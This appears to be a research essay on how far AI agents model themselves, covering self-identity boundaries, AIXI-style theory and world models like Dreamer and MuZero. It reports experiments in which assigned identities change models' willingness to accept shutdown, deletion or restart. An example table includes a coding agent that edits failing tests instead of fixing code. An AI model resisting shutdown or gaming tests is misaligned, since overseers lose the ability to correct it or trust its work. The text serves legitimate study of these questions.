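The first route covers systems as different as Dreamer, an agent that practises inside its own learned simulation, and Genie, a network that generates worlds to explore. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model, so evidence from this route depends on what each model predicts.

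One objection is that these routes give an agent knowledge of different things, and perhaps none gives it an understanding of its weights, which determine most of what a trained network does. An agent that can read the billions of numbers in its own weight file still can't tell from them how it will answer the next question. The four routes also don't necessarily combine into one self-model. An agent could know from its code that it has a search tool, and from its training data that AI assistants often give in to pushback, without working out that it tends to drop correct search results when a user objects. An agent can know its habits without knowing its weights, as people can know theirs without knowing their synapses, but that doesn't show that it understands its own implementation.

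The other objection is that a model can draw on text about AI in general to produce a fluent self-description. Blandfort and Pawar's comparison with questions about AI agents in general fits this objection. A consistent self-description isn't much reassurance either, because it can be stable without being accurate. *The Artificial Self* (2026) reports that models generally prefer coherent identities, but *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* repeated one of its experiments with identity descriptions that contained logical contradictions and found that these can be stable too.

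A borrowed description can still become true. A model that learns that assistants are cautious may become cautious as a result. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* describes an experiment from *The Artificial Self* in which an AI assistant had a choice between a harmful action and being shut down. Changing the assistant's description of its identity affected its choices about as much as changing its goal. To find out whether a self-description is about the particular network giving it, researchers could change the network's behaviour through further training, without telling it about the change, and check whether its self-description changes too.

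### Several gaps

A third position is that there is no single gap. A system can learn more about its body or situation while its knowledge of its weights falls further behind. The answer also depends on what we count as the system, and *The Artificial Self* argues that one running instance, the model and the persona are all coherent choices. For example, an agent system whose harness contains a file describing its tools has a self-description that the network alone lacks.

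Chen and colleagues illustrate how uneven these abilities can be. They gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the images and joint angles and asked which of the two bodies was the robot's. The models were right between 43% and 63% of the time, roughly as often as guessing would be. This doesn't measure the models' self-knowledge, because the body wasn't theirs, but a language model that controlled a robot would need the skill. The specialised network has the skill but can't describe itself in words.

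The three positions predict different results:

| Evidence | Widening | Closing | Several gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned world models | They represent the surroundings and little about the agent | They represent the body and increasingly the policy | They represent the body much better than the policy |
| Predictions of own behaviour | No better than those of an outsider with the same record | Better than an outsider's, by a growing margin | Better for some kinds of behaviour only |
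| Reports of internal states | They rarely change when the state changes | They follow the state more and more closely | They follow some states and miss others |
| Access to own code | It adds little that agents use to predict or correct themselves | Agents use it to predict and correct themselves | It helps with the harness but not the weights |
| Successive generations | The share of relevant facts that systems represent falls | That share rises | It rises for some targets and falls for others |

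Almost any mixture of results seems to confirm the several-gaps position, so it is worth testing only if it specifies in advance which gaps will narrow. The most natural version predicts progress on bodies, situations and harnesses but not on weights. It would count against the position if models that improved on one target reliably improved on all the others by a similar amount, since that would suggest a single underlying ability.

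## Whether the self is the network weights or the whole agent system

The size of the self-modelling gap depends partly on where we draw the boundary of the system. Suppose a coding agent reads its own system prompt, the standing instructions its developers place before every conversation. If the prompt is part of the agent, the agent has learned something about itself, but if the agent is only the network, it has learned something about its surroundings. The boundary can also affect whether the gap is narrowing. When developers give an agent more notes and tools that it can read, the gap may narrow for the agent system while staying the same for the network.

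This problem is older than language-model agents. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) points out that in a simple learning program it isn't always clear which lines of code are the agent and which are the environment. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) discusses an agent that processes its observations with a neural network. We could draw the agent's boundary around the whole network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers, and even the optimal policy can change with the choice. If only the last few layers are the agent, the earlier layers belong to the environment, and a model of what they do is an environment model. The paper's argument is philosophical and concerns agency, but it also applies to self-models, because nobody can count the facts about a self without saying what the self includes.

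### Six boundaries

*The Artificial Self* lists six things an AI system could be referring to when it talks about itself. The simplest is the weights. Many machines can run the same weights at once, and weights stored on a disk do nothing until a machine runs them.

The persona is the pattern of behaviour that prompting and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) produce. A different set of weights could show the same pattern. Anthropic has proposed a "persona selection model", in which the assistant is one of many characters that the network can simulate. If that is right, the statement "I always ask before I delete a file" could be true of the character but false of the network, which might simulate a careless character under a different prompt.

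A conversation instance is one chat, including its accumulated text and the model answering. Different computers may produce successive replies, which makes the instance seem too scattered to be a single thing. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a discussion of the philosopher David Chalmers's views, compares it to an online shopping cart, which customers treat as one cart even though it also runs on machines around the world.

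The scaffolded system is the network plus its harness. A lineage is a succession of related models with some continuity of persona, such as the versions of Claude. A collective is all the instances of the same weights running at one time. *The Artificial Self* compares the collective to a beehive, which can sacrifice individual bees for the good of the hive.

Some of these candidates for the self contain others, while the persona and the weights only overlap. They also differ in how much self-knowledge is possible. A collective of 400 separate conversations has a large self-modelling gap almost by construction, because information from one conversation doesn't reach the others.

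### What an assigned identity changes

*The Artificial Self* used system prompts to give models different identities. In its shutdown test, changing the assistant's identity affected its choices about as much as changing its goal. Another test measured whether models would keep an assigned identity. Each model rated, on a five-point scale, how much it would like to switch to each of seven identities. One described the model as its weights, and another was the same description with added contradictions. The contradictory one scored far below the rest, and Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 gave it the lowest possible rating. In a further experiment, a model's description of its own nature shifted with the assumptions of the person it was talking to, even when the conversation seemed to be about something else.

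*Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* repeated the switching test with contradictory versions of six identities, in 4,200 trials on five models. Every coherent identity had a higher average rating than its contradictory version. But models that started with a contradictory identity tended to favour it. Averaged over the models, the starting identity received the highest rating in 36 of 48 set-ups. This was mostly due to GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, which favoured their contradictory starting identity in every set-up. Claude Opus 4.6 usually identified the contradictions and sometimes explained them away.

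A system prompt is easy to replace, so Hao and Ho used fine-tuning. They trained five open-weight models to take on each of five identities, such as the weights or the running process, with 1,200 short dialogues per identity. The dialogues stated what "I" refers to and when it ends, and contained no wishes, intentions or value judgements. The models then considered proposals to change their own deployment. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected a plan to replace and delete the weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models. Those trained to identify with the running process rejected a restart 52 points more often.

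Models that identified with their weights approved a shutdown in 74% of responses when an identical deployment would take over the work, but in only 18% when an unrelated one would. The original models approved 47% and 58%, respectively. The models were choosing between options in hypothetical scenarios, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so the results provide little evidence about what an agent with real tools would do.

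The experiments suggest that a model's idea of its own boundary can affect its choices, but they don't show where that boundary is. Hao and Ho installed five incompatible identities, and each changed behaviour roughly as expected from its definition. The training also didn't teach the models anything about what their weights contained. A model's answer to "what are you?" may therefore reflect its latest training or prompt, so researchers who want to measure the gap need some other way to choose which boundary to use.

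### Four criteria

Suppose a coding agent has fixed weights stored on a company's server, a system prompt, a memory file where it keeps notes between conversations, and tools whose code it can edit. It has no internet access and is working on a customer's program. Four properties might make something part of this agent.

| Item | Does it shape behaviour across tasks? | Does it persist between conversations? | Can the agent read it? | Can the agent change it? |
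|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| System prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memory file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Current conversation | This task only | No | Yes | Only by adding to it |
| Customer's program | This task only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The customer's program passes three of the four tests, and the weights pass only two. Yet hardly anyone would call that program part of the agent, while the weights determine most of what the agent does. Being able to read or change something is evidently a poor guide to whether it belongs to the system.

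To find out what causes the behaviour, we can change one part and keep the others constant. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, did something close to this with an assistant built on GPT-4.1 mini. Its self-description file originally told it to be careful and to acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description of a concise, decisive assistant, let it collect memories, and then restored the original file but kept the memories. Another model scored how strongly the assistant's answers showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 with the original description and no memories, 7.0 with the new description and memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that remained was

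(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

Since the self-description was back to normal, the memories must have caused most of what was left. The test had only five tasks. The memories also recorded that users liked speed and confidence, so the assistant may just have been trying to please them. Still, anyone who ignored the memory file would have predicted the wrong style.

The causes of an agent's behaviour have no obvious boundary, since the customer's request also affects what the agent does. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes a formal way to separate an agent from its environment, the Markov blanket, which is the set of variables through which all statistical interaction between the two passes. But even this boundary can move. When a skilled craftsman works with specialised tools, it isn't clear whether the tools lie inside or outside it.

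Persistence separates lasting influences from passing ones. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) notes that language models are stateless, meaning they keep no record of one call when they handle the next. The weights supply the same habits each time, but anything the agent remembers from yesterday has to come from something the harness saved. For the coding agent, causes and persistence together pick out the scaffolded system, which consists of the weights, prompt, memory file and tool code.

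The other two criteria, what an agent can observe and what it can change, are better used after the boundary is set. If an agent included only what it can observe, the self-modelling gap would be zero by definition. What an agent can change matters for control, since knowing that a tool is faulty is more useful to an agent that can rewrite the tool. But a boundary based on this criterion would exclude the weights, which the agent in this example can't rewrite even though they determine much of what it does.

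### Eight facts about the coding agent

Here are eight invented facts about the same agent. A fact counts as about the self if it concerns something inside the boundary, so a fact about the current model also counts when the boundary is drawn around the model's whole lineage.

| Fact | Weights | Persona | Instance | Scaffolded system | Lineage | Collective | Can the agent look it up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
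| The network has 64 layers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Under any prompt, it tends to edit a failing test instead of fixing the code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Its prompt tells it to ask before deleting files | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Its memory file, unopened so far today, contains an outdated note | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Its search tool returns only the first 50 matches | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
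| It has changed three files in this conversation | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Another 400 copies of the network are running | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| The developer has already trained a successor | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Facts it can look up, out of all facts about the self** | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 5 | |

A self-model has to be something the system uses, so a note that the agent never opens doesn't help it. Training data can also supply facts, such as the layer count, without any lookup. If we set both points aside and count only the facts each system can look up, the relative gap is 100% for the weights and about 33% for the scaffolded system. The fact that probably matters most to the customer, the habit of editing failing tests, belongs to the self under all six boundaries but isn't recorded in any file.

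Now suppose the developers leave the network alone and add tools whose code contains ten new relevant facts. If the agent can read the code, it can look up 14 of the 16 facts about the scaffolded system, and the relative gap falls from 33% to 12.5%. If the tools run on another company's servers and their code is hidden, the agent can still look up only 4 of the 16, and the gap rises to 75%. The gap for the weights is 100% throughout. Counting the whole agent system as the self therefore doesn't automatically favour the view that the gap is closing.

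### The extended mind

The best-known argument for a wide boundary was originally about people. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people going to a museum. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in the notebook where he writes down what he needs to remember. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga. If we say that Inga knew the address before she thought about it, we should also say that Otto knew it before he looked it up, and then part of his memory is outside his head.

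Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always carries it, finds things in it easily and trusts it without checking. They don't claim this for everything a person consults. The coding agent's memory file is in much the same position as the notebook if the harness supplies it in every conversation and the agent acts on the notes, but a manual that the agent opened once is not.

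Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, two philosophers who reject the extended mind, reply that being coupled to a thing doesn't make it part of you. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms, and the bending in turn affects the room's temperature, but only the strip bends. They also argue that thoughts have meaning of their own, while the marks in Otto's notebook have meaning only because people have agreed on how to read them.

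Clark answers the first objection by saying that nobody thinks the notebook remembers anything by itself. A single neuron doesn't either, but it can still be part of a system that does. Other defenders stress that Otto both writes and reads the notebook as steps in remembering, which makes him and the notebook more closely integrated than a strip of metal and the air around it. The objection about meaning is awkward to apply to language models, because philosophers also dispute whether anything inside a network has meaning of its own. If nothing does, requiring such meaning excludes the weights as well as the memory file.

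Clark shows that a part needn't be able to think, but he doesn't explain when a coupled object becomes a part. The self-modelling gap concerns the facts that determine a system's behaviour, so studying it doesn't require a theory of thinking. To help find those facts, researchers could swap the memory files of two agents that have different networks. Any habits that moved with the files would depend on the files, and any that stayed behind would depend on the networks or the rest of the harness. Adams and Aizawa still have an important point, since connecting a network to a readable memory file doesn't by itself give the network knowledge of its own weights.

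Hao and Ho also trained models to identify with an extended self, made up of their weights and the tools, access and memory through which they act. Losing a tool was meant to leave such a model diminished but still itself. These versions recognised an identical deployment as themselves in 85% to 100% of responses, depending on the model. But they were no more likely than the original models to keep their tools. When they chose three things to carry over to a new deployment, they included their tool connections 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the original models.

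### Fixing the boundary before measuring

If the boundary is a choice, someone who wants the gap to disappear can draw the boundary around only the files that the coding agent can read. A subtler way to shrink the gap is to measure the weights last year and the scaffolded system this year. In the example, the gap would then fall from 100% to 33% even if the agent had not changed.

Researchers should fix the boundary of the self before measuring the gap and keep it constant over time. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but speed measurements are comparable because everyone measures from the road. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles should govern the choice of frame for agency, but for the self-modelling gap, the choice can depend on the question being asked. Someone who wants to know what end-to-end training does to a network's self-knowledge should measure the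 network with the harness held constant, while someone who has to rely on the finished agent should measure the whole system.

Because developers keep adding files, a constant boundary has to be a rule that researchers apply in the same way to each version, rather than a fixed list of files. One such rule is "the network and everything the harness loads or runs". Researchers could also report the result for the network alone, so that readers can see whether an improvement came from the network or from better notes.

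## Whether training rewards a system for modelling itself

Developers can always give an agent a file that describes it, but whether the network develops its own self-model depends mostly on training, which tends to keep whatever improves the score. If self-models rarely improve the score, end-to-end training will mostly leave them out, which is a premise of the argument that the gap is widening. The argument that the gap is closing depends on self-models improving the score often. Theories of ideal agents help here because a theorist can add a self-model to an agent's definition and work out what changes.

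### An ideal agent without a self-model

Marcus Hutter defined AIXI in 2000 as a formal standard for the most capable agent possible. AIXI considers, roughly, every environment that a computer program could produce. Each starts with a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. After each observation, AIXI gives more weight to the environments that predicted it well. It then compares every possible course of action under this weighted mixture and takes the first step of the best one.

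Every environment in AIXI's mixture takes AIXI's actions as input and doesn't predict them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. A robot running AIXI could learn that water stops its wheels from turning, but it couldn't represent the possibility that water in its processor would change how it chose its actions.

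AIXI also can't model an environment that contains another AIXI. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its mixture, so none of those environments contains an AIXI agent. If the real environment does contain one, the usual guarantee that AIXI's predictions will become accurate no longer applies.

AIXI has no self-model, yet it performs as well as any agent can, averaged over the environments it considers. This is good theoretical support for the view that the gap is widening. But AIXI has unlimited computation, which real systems never have.

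### Self-prediction as a substitute for search

Suppose an agent has two possible actions and two possible observations at each step. To plan 20 steps ahead by brute force, it has to consider 4^20 sequences, more than a trillion.

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced most of this search with a self-model. Their agent, Self-AIXI, treats its own policy as unknown. Alongside AIXI's mixture of environments, ξ, it has a mixture of possible policies, ζ. Whenever it acts, it gives more weight to the policies that would have chosen that action. After a history h, it picks the action a with the highest value of

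Q(h, a) = expected reward from taking a now and then following ζ in ξ.

Self-AIXI predicts what would happen if it took a given action now and then carried on as usual. The action it chooses is at least as good as its usual behaviour, so its behaviour improves, and the self-model then learns the improved behaviour. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's in the long run. The proof assumes that Self-AIXI's real policy is one of the candidates in ζ, and that a single unusual action doesn't leave the agent much further from the best possible play. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

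MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and Atari games, searches a few moves ahead, trains its network to predict the moves that the search chose, and uses the predictions to guide later searches. Its training rewards a self-model, since better predictions of its own choices help it play better. The self-model covers MuZero's moves but not the size of its network or the hardware that runs it.

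An agent that could plan without limit would not need to predict its own later actions, because it would work out the best action at every step. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead has to use its self-model to predict what it will do after that. In *No Selves, No Consciousness*, Bennett (2026) also argues that limited resources force agents to represent themselves. One of his theorems states that if an agent can do better by treating an event it caused differently from an identical event it merely observed, its internal state must record which of the two happened. For example, a robot that sees a door swing open should learn something about its own strength only if it pushed the door. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption, and the record could be a single bit, so it is weak support for a richer self-model.

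### Adding the agent to its own world model

Catt and colleagues assumed that Self-AIXI's policy was among its candidates, but this is hard to arrange. The policy depends on the mixture of candidates, so adding the policy to the mixture can change the policy.

Theorists solved this problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, even when those programs can consult the same device. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly at the threshold, which here is one half. It answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time, and the random answer is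 allowed.

An AIXI-like agent with a reflective oracle is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so it can include itself and its copies among them. Wyeth and Hutter regard this agent, reflective AIXI, as an excellent approach to embedded agency. No computer can run the oracle exactly, but a program can converge on the answers of some reflective oracles by revising its guesses forever. All the agents must also consult the same oracle, which determines in advance how their predictions of one another are reconciled.

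Self-AIXI also cannot learn about its surroundings from its own actions, because it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Joint AIXI removes this separation by using one mixture to predict the whole sequence of actions and observations. This is the most direct way to put an agent inside its own world model, but it can make the agent's predictions worse.

Wyeth and Hutter showed this with an environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never settles on this rule. The probability it assigns to the whole series of rewards, given the actions, falls to zero as the series gets longer. AIXI's ordinary mixture keeps that probability above a fixed positive number, which is possible only if it learns the rule. However, the actions in the proof come from an adversary, and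 no program could generate them. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would fail when it picks its own actions.

Normalising the predictor's probabilities restores learning in this environment. The probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some programs in the mixture stop producing output, and normalising divides each one by their sum. If the predictor gives 0.60 to the correct reward and 0.01 to the wrong one, the normalised probability of the correct reward is 0.60/0.61, or about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter proved that the normalised probability of the correct observation approaches 1 whatever the actions are, provided the environment is deterministic and the interaction never ends. The original predictor therefore keeps reserving probability for the sequence ending, rather than coming to expect the wrong reward. Whether normalising also works for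 environments with random outcomes is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it does.

These results are slight evidence against the view that the gap is closing. An agent that predicts its own actions has a harder problem than one that takes them as given, and difficulty predicting itself can also make its predictions of the world worse.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The framework that Meulemans and colleagues, mostly at Google, published in 2025 also uses a single predictor, but ensures that the agent itself is among the possibilities the predictor considers. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes the agent together with its surroundings. The predictor, ρ, has two parts:

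- the self-model, ρ(next action | history);
- the environment model, ρ(next observation | history, next action).

Both parts come from the same mixture of universes. When the agent acts, it gives more weight to the universes in which it would have acted that way, and this can change what it expects from everything else in them. The twin prisoner's dilemma shows why this matters. The agent's payoffs are:

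| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the agent expects the other player to cooperate with probability q, whatever the agent does. Cooperating is worth 2q on average, and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, so defecting is better by 1 whatever the value of q.

Now suppose the agent thinks there is a probability s that the other player is an exact copy, which will make the same choice. If it isn't a copy, it cooperates with probability q as before. The values become:

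- cooperating: 2s + 2(1 − s)q;
- defecting: s + (1 − s)(1 + 2q) = 1 + 2(1 − s)q.

The difference is 2s − 1, so cooperating is better whenever s is above one half.

The agent can learn s by playing. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, two identical agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round, so neither cooperates in order to earn rewards later. Suppose each starts with s = 0.1. Suppose also that an unrelated player would defect in the first round with probability 1/2, and that each further round of defection halves the probability again. After four rounds of mutual defection, an unrelated player had only a 1/16 chance of matching the agent every time, while a copy was certain to. Bayes' rule gives

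s = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/16) = 0.64.

After three rounds, s is still 0.47, so the agents defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round onwards. Over ten rounds each earns 4 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 16, while two agents that always defect earn 10 each. If s starts too low, the agents in the original example never stop defecting.

A self-model alone isn't enough to produce this result. Self-AIXI also predicts its own actions, but it would always defect because it doesn't treat them as evidence about the other player. Treating its own actions as evidence can also trap an agent. If any departure from its habits would convince it that it lives in a world with low rewards, it will never depart from them and never discover its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues proved that for any deterministic policy, some set of starting beliefs can lock an agent into it this way.

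They also argue that s should start fairly high, because a universe with two identical agents takes only about half as long to describe as one with two different agents. Bennett objects that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. On about 31% of tasks in his simulations, the shortest rule differed from his preferred rule, the one that left the most future possibilities open, and the shortest rule did worse. His main scoring method makes his preferred rule optimal by construction, although that rule also did better when he relaxed the assumption behind the method. His simulations didn't involve copies, so they cast doubt on the general preference for short descriptions but don't show what s should be.

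### Whether competence requires a self-model

The strongest result about what competent agents must represent is Richens and colleagues' theorem that an agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate model of its environment. The proof runs planning in reverse, deriving the world model from the agent's policy and goal.

The original theorem covers agents with deterministic policies in finite environments, and Cifuentes also proved a version for less general agents. Neither version recovers anything about how the agent chooses its actions.

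A matching theorem about self-models would be trivial. Richens and colleagues count an agent as containing a model if someone can reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. Anyone can reconstruct an agent's policy by recording what it does in every situation, so by this standard even a lookup table would contain a perfect model of itself.

An environment that contains a copy of the agent is a partial exception. A sufficiently general agent would have to model how the copy behaves, which would give it an accurate description of its own policy. But it could treat the copy as just another moving object. To cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma, it would also have to represent that it and the copy are likely to make the same choice.

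### What real training rewards

Language models first learn to predict the next token in existing text. Meulemans and colleagues compare these models to their own agents, because the text can include both actions and observations. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* lists models that predict both among what researchers now call world models. But people, not the model, took most of the actions in the text. This stage of training rewards a model for predicting how a programmer would respond to an error message, even if the model would respond differently.

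When the model later writes its own text by sampling directly from its next-token probabilities, those probabilities are its policy. They therefore exactly match its chance of writing each token, without any additional self-model. The model would need one to predict something further ahead, such as whether it will still be following its plan after a hundred steps. Next-token training doesn't directly score such predictions.

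Reinforcement learning does train on the model's own behaviour. But the usual methods for language models are model-free, meaning they adjust the policy directly according to reward, without using a predictive model to plan. As Meulemans and colleagues point out, these methods use the pretrained predictor only as a starting point for the policy. The model gets a higher score for solving a problem, whether or not it could have predicted how it would do so.

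Many model-free methods still train one prediction about the agent, the value function, which estimates how much reward the agent will receive if it keeps following its current policy. Suppose the two-room robots earn a point if they are in the dark room after their next move. From the lit room, the expected reward is 0.8 points for robot A and only 0.2 for robot B, even though their surroundings are identical. An accurate value function therefore reflects the robot's policy. But it combines the policy and the environment in a single number, so a low value could be due to either. Some popular methods for training language models don't use a value function.

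Neither of the two main stages of training rewards a model much for predicting its own behaviour. Next-token training mostly rewards it for predicting people's behaviour, and model-free reinforcement learning trains it on its own behaviour without rewarding it for predicting that behaviour. MuZero is trained on its own behaviour and rewarded for predicting it, which is why its self-model helps it.

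Companies also run many agents on the same base model, which puts those agents in a situation closer to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that such agents could use their similarity to coordinate with little communication. But a model's weights don't change when it meets copies of itself in deployment. Training would reward recognising the similarity only if the copies trained together on tasks where doing so improved their scores.

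The most impressive results in multi-agent training so far come from purely competitive games and purely cooperative tasks. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, two copies of a system can't both gain by cooperating. In a cooperative task, agents can often learn to coordinate from experience without representing that they are alike. Mixed situations such as the prisoner's dilemma would reward self-modelling more, but Meulemans and colleagues describe learning in them as an unsolved challenge. The agents in their theorems are uncomputable, so the theorems don't show that a neural network would learn the same behaviour.

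### Whether the pressure is growing

The conditions that make self-models useful are becoming more common. As tasks get longer, brute-force planning takes much more computation. In the earlier example, going from 20 steps to 40 multiplies the number of sequences by another trillion. An agent that can predict its later behaviour can avoid much of that search. Developers have also moved beyond imitating human data to reinforcement learning on models' own behaviour, and more agents now share a base model.

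Growing pressure on systems to model themselves is therefore plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A network can learn to act well on long tasks without learning to predict its own actions, and model-free training doesn't directly reward such predictions. The most direct evidence comes from MuZero and the five small environments that Catt and colleagues tested, where self-prediction was useful because designers had built it into the agent. To show that ordinary training increasingly rewards self-models, researchers would have to find that networks rely on them more as tasks get longer or as copies of the same network become more common.

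Even if training increasingly rewards self-modelling, it mostly rewards systems for knowing how they behave. Self-AIXI, MuZero and the embedded agents all benefit from predicting their own actions, and they would benefit just as much if a different network produced the same actions. An agent gains from knowing its layer count or its processor only if it can act on that fact, such as by moving to a faster machine or rewriting its own code.

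## What learned world models and simulators represent of the agent

If training restores any of the self-descriptions that engineers removed, learned world models are a natural place to look for them, because a model's inputs and outputs largely determine what it has to represent. The usual definition leaves little room for the agent. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write a world model as

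p(next state, next observation, reward | current state, action),

which is an environment model with a reward added. Another survey, by Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, treats the world model and the agent as separate components. The agent supplies experience, and the world model predicts what its actions will lead to.

Some systems don't keep to this definition. Putting a different policy in control is one way to test how much of the agent a model contains. If the model predicts as well as before, it probably contains little about the original policy.

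### Dreamer

DreamerV3 learns a simulation of its environment, called a world model, and practises inside it. An actor chooses actions, and a critic estimates how much reward will follow. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) ran DreamerV3 with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots.

At each step t, the world model computes:

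- a memory of everything so far, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁);
- a compressed description of the present moment, zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, xₜ);
- a guess at that description without the sensors, ẑₜ ~ p(z | hₜ);
- predictions of the sensor reading, the reward and whether the episode will continue, all from hₜ and zₜ.

Here x is the sensor reading, such as a camera image, and a is the action. Training brings the guess ẑ closer to the description z, so the model learns to predict what the sensors will register next. The model takes actions as inputs and never has to predict them, so its score doesn't directly reward it for representing how the actor chooses them.

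Dreamer practises by starting from a moment in its stored experience and simulating what follows without sensor input. The actor picks an action based on h and z, the memory updates, and the model's prediction ẑ replaces the description the sensors would have supplied. The model then predicts the reward, and the cycle repeats for 16 steps. Afterwards, the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than the critic predicted. In the real environment, DreamerV3 takes the actor's chosen action without first simulating future steps.

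The world model therefore does not predict the policy, even though the policy acts inside it. The model can include the agent's body, position and past actions, but none of the equations above would change if a different actor replaced the current one. The two-room robots A and B could share one Dreamer world model if it had learned from enough experience of both staying and crossing.

The critic does depend on the policy, although like any value function it blends the policy with the environment. Dreamer gives each reward 0.997 times the weight of a reward one step earlier. If every step brought the same reward, the first 16 steps would account for only

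1 − 0.997¹⁶ ≈ 5%

of the total, and the critic would have to supply the other 95%. Dreamer thus relies heavily on an estimate that depends on its own future behaviour.

### A barrier inside Dreamer 4

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presented a successor, Dreamer 4, that learned the video game Minecraft without playing it during training. It trained only on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions.

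Dreamer 4 is trained in three stages. First, a large network learns to restore noisy, compressed video frames, given the earlier frames and the actions. Next, the developers add inputs called agent tokens, which carry the current task, and train the network to predict rewards and the players' upcoming actions from them. Finally, Dreamer 4 practises in scenarios the large network generates, which changes only the small networks that choose actions and estimate value. The large network stays frozen, so it can't learn anything about the policy that this practice produces.

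The agent tokens can read everything else in the network, but nothing else can read them. Hafner and colleagues deliberately kept the agent's purposes out of the world model to prevent what they call causal confusion, which could make its predictions worse. If the part that predicts the video had access to the task "chop down a tree", it could learn that trees fall when the task calls for wood, and then show a tree falling even if the agent pressed the wrong keys. With the barrier, the task can influence the predicted future only through the agent's actions.

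They also put a different policy in control, by letting a person play inside the model. The person managed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall and riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. This is good evidence that Dreamer 4's world model doesn't depend on Dreamer 4's policy. (The policy itself obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long games and a diamond in 0.7%, which no earlier agent had managed from recordings alone.)

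The model does represent what actions do, and it learns this from relatively few examples. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model gained 85% or 100% of the accuracy that a full set of actions would have added, depending on how they measured image quality. Its knowledge of what the controls do is evidently not tied to particular scenery. When they supplied actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, the model still achieved about 76% to 80% of the full benefit in two other parts of the game, which look very different and which it knew only from video without actions.

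The model probably also learned something about agents from the videos without actions. To predict the next frame without data on which key the player pressed, a network has to account for what players usually do. But those players were people, so anything it learned this way is about other agents.

### MuZero's prediction of its own moves

Of these systems, MuZero comes closest to having a model of its own policy. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe a network with three parts:

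- s⁰ = h(observations so far), which turns what MuZero has observed into an internal state;
- rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), which takes a hypothetical action and gives the reward and the next internal state;
- pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ), which gives the probability of each next move and the expected outcome.

The internal states only have to support good predictions of rewards, outcomes and moves. They don't have to match the real state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen.

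Before each real move, MuZero searches through possible continuations, 800 in board games and 50 in Atari. The share of the search that went to each move becomes the training target for p, so the network learns to predict what the whole system, network and search together, will choose.

MuZero's policy prediction pᵏ approximates P(next action | observations so far, k hypothetical actions). An agent model, P(actions | observations), would also take as input the observations that follow those hypothetical actions. In chess and Go, nothing is hidden and the moves determine the position, so these later observations would add no information and p amounts to an agent model. It covers positions that MuZero will never reach in a real game. Because MuZero learns board games by playing against itself, p also predicts the opponent's moves.

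At each imagined position, MuZero's search explores the move with the highest value of

Q + c · p · √N / (1 + n),

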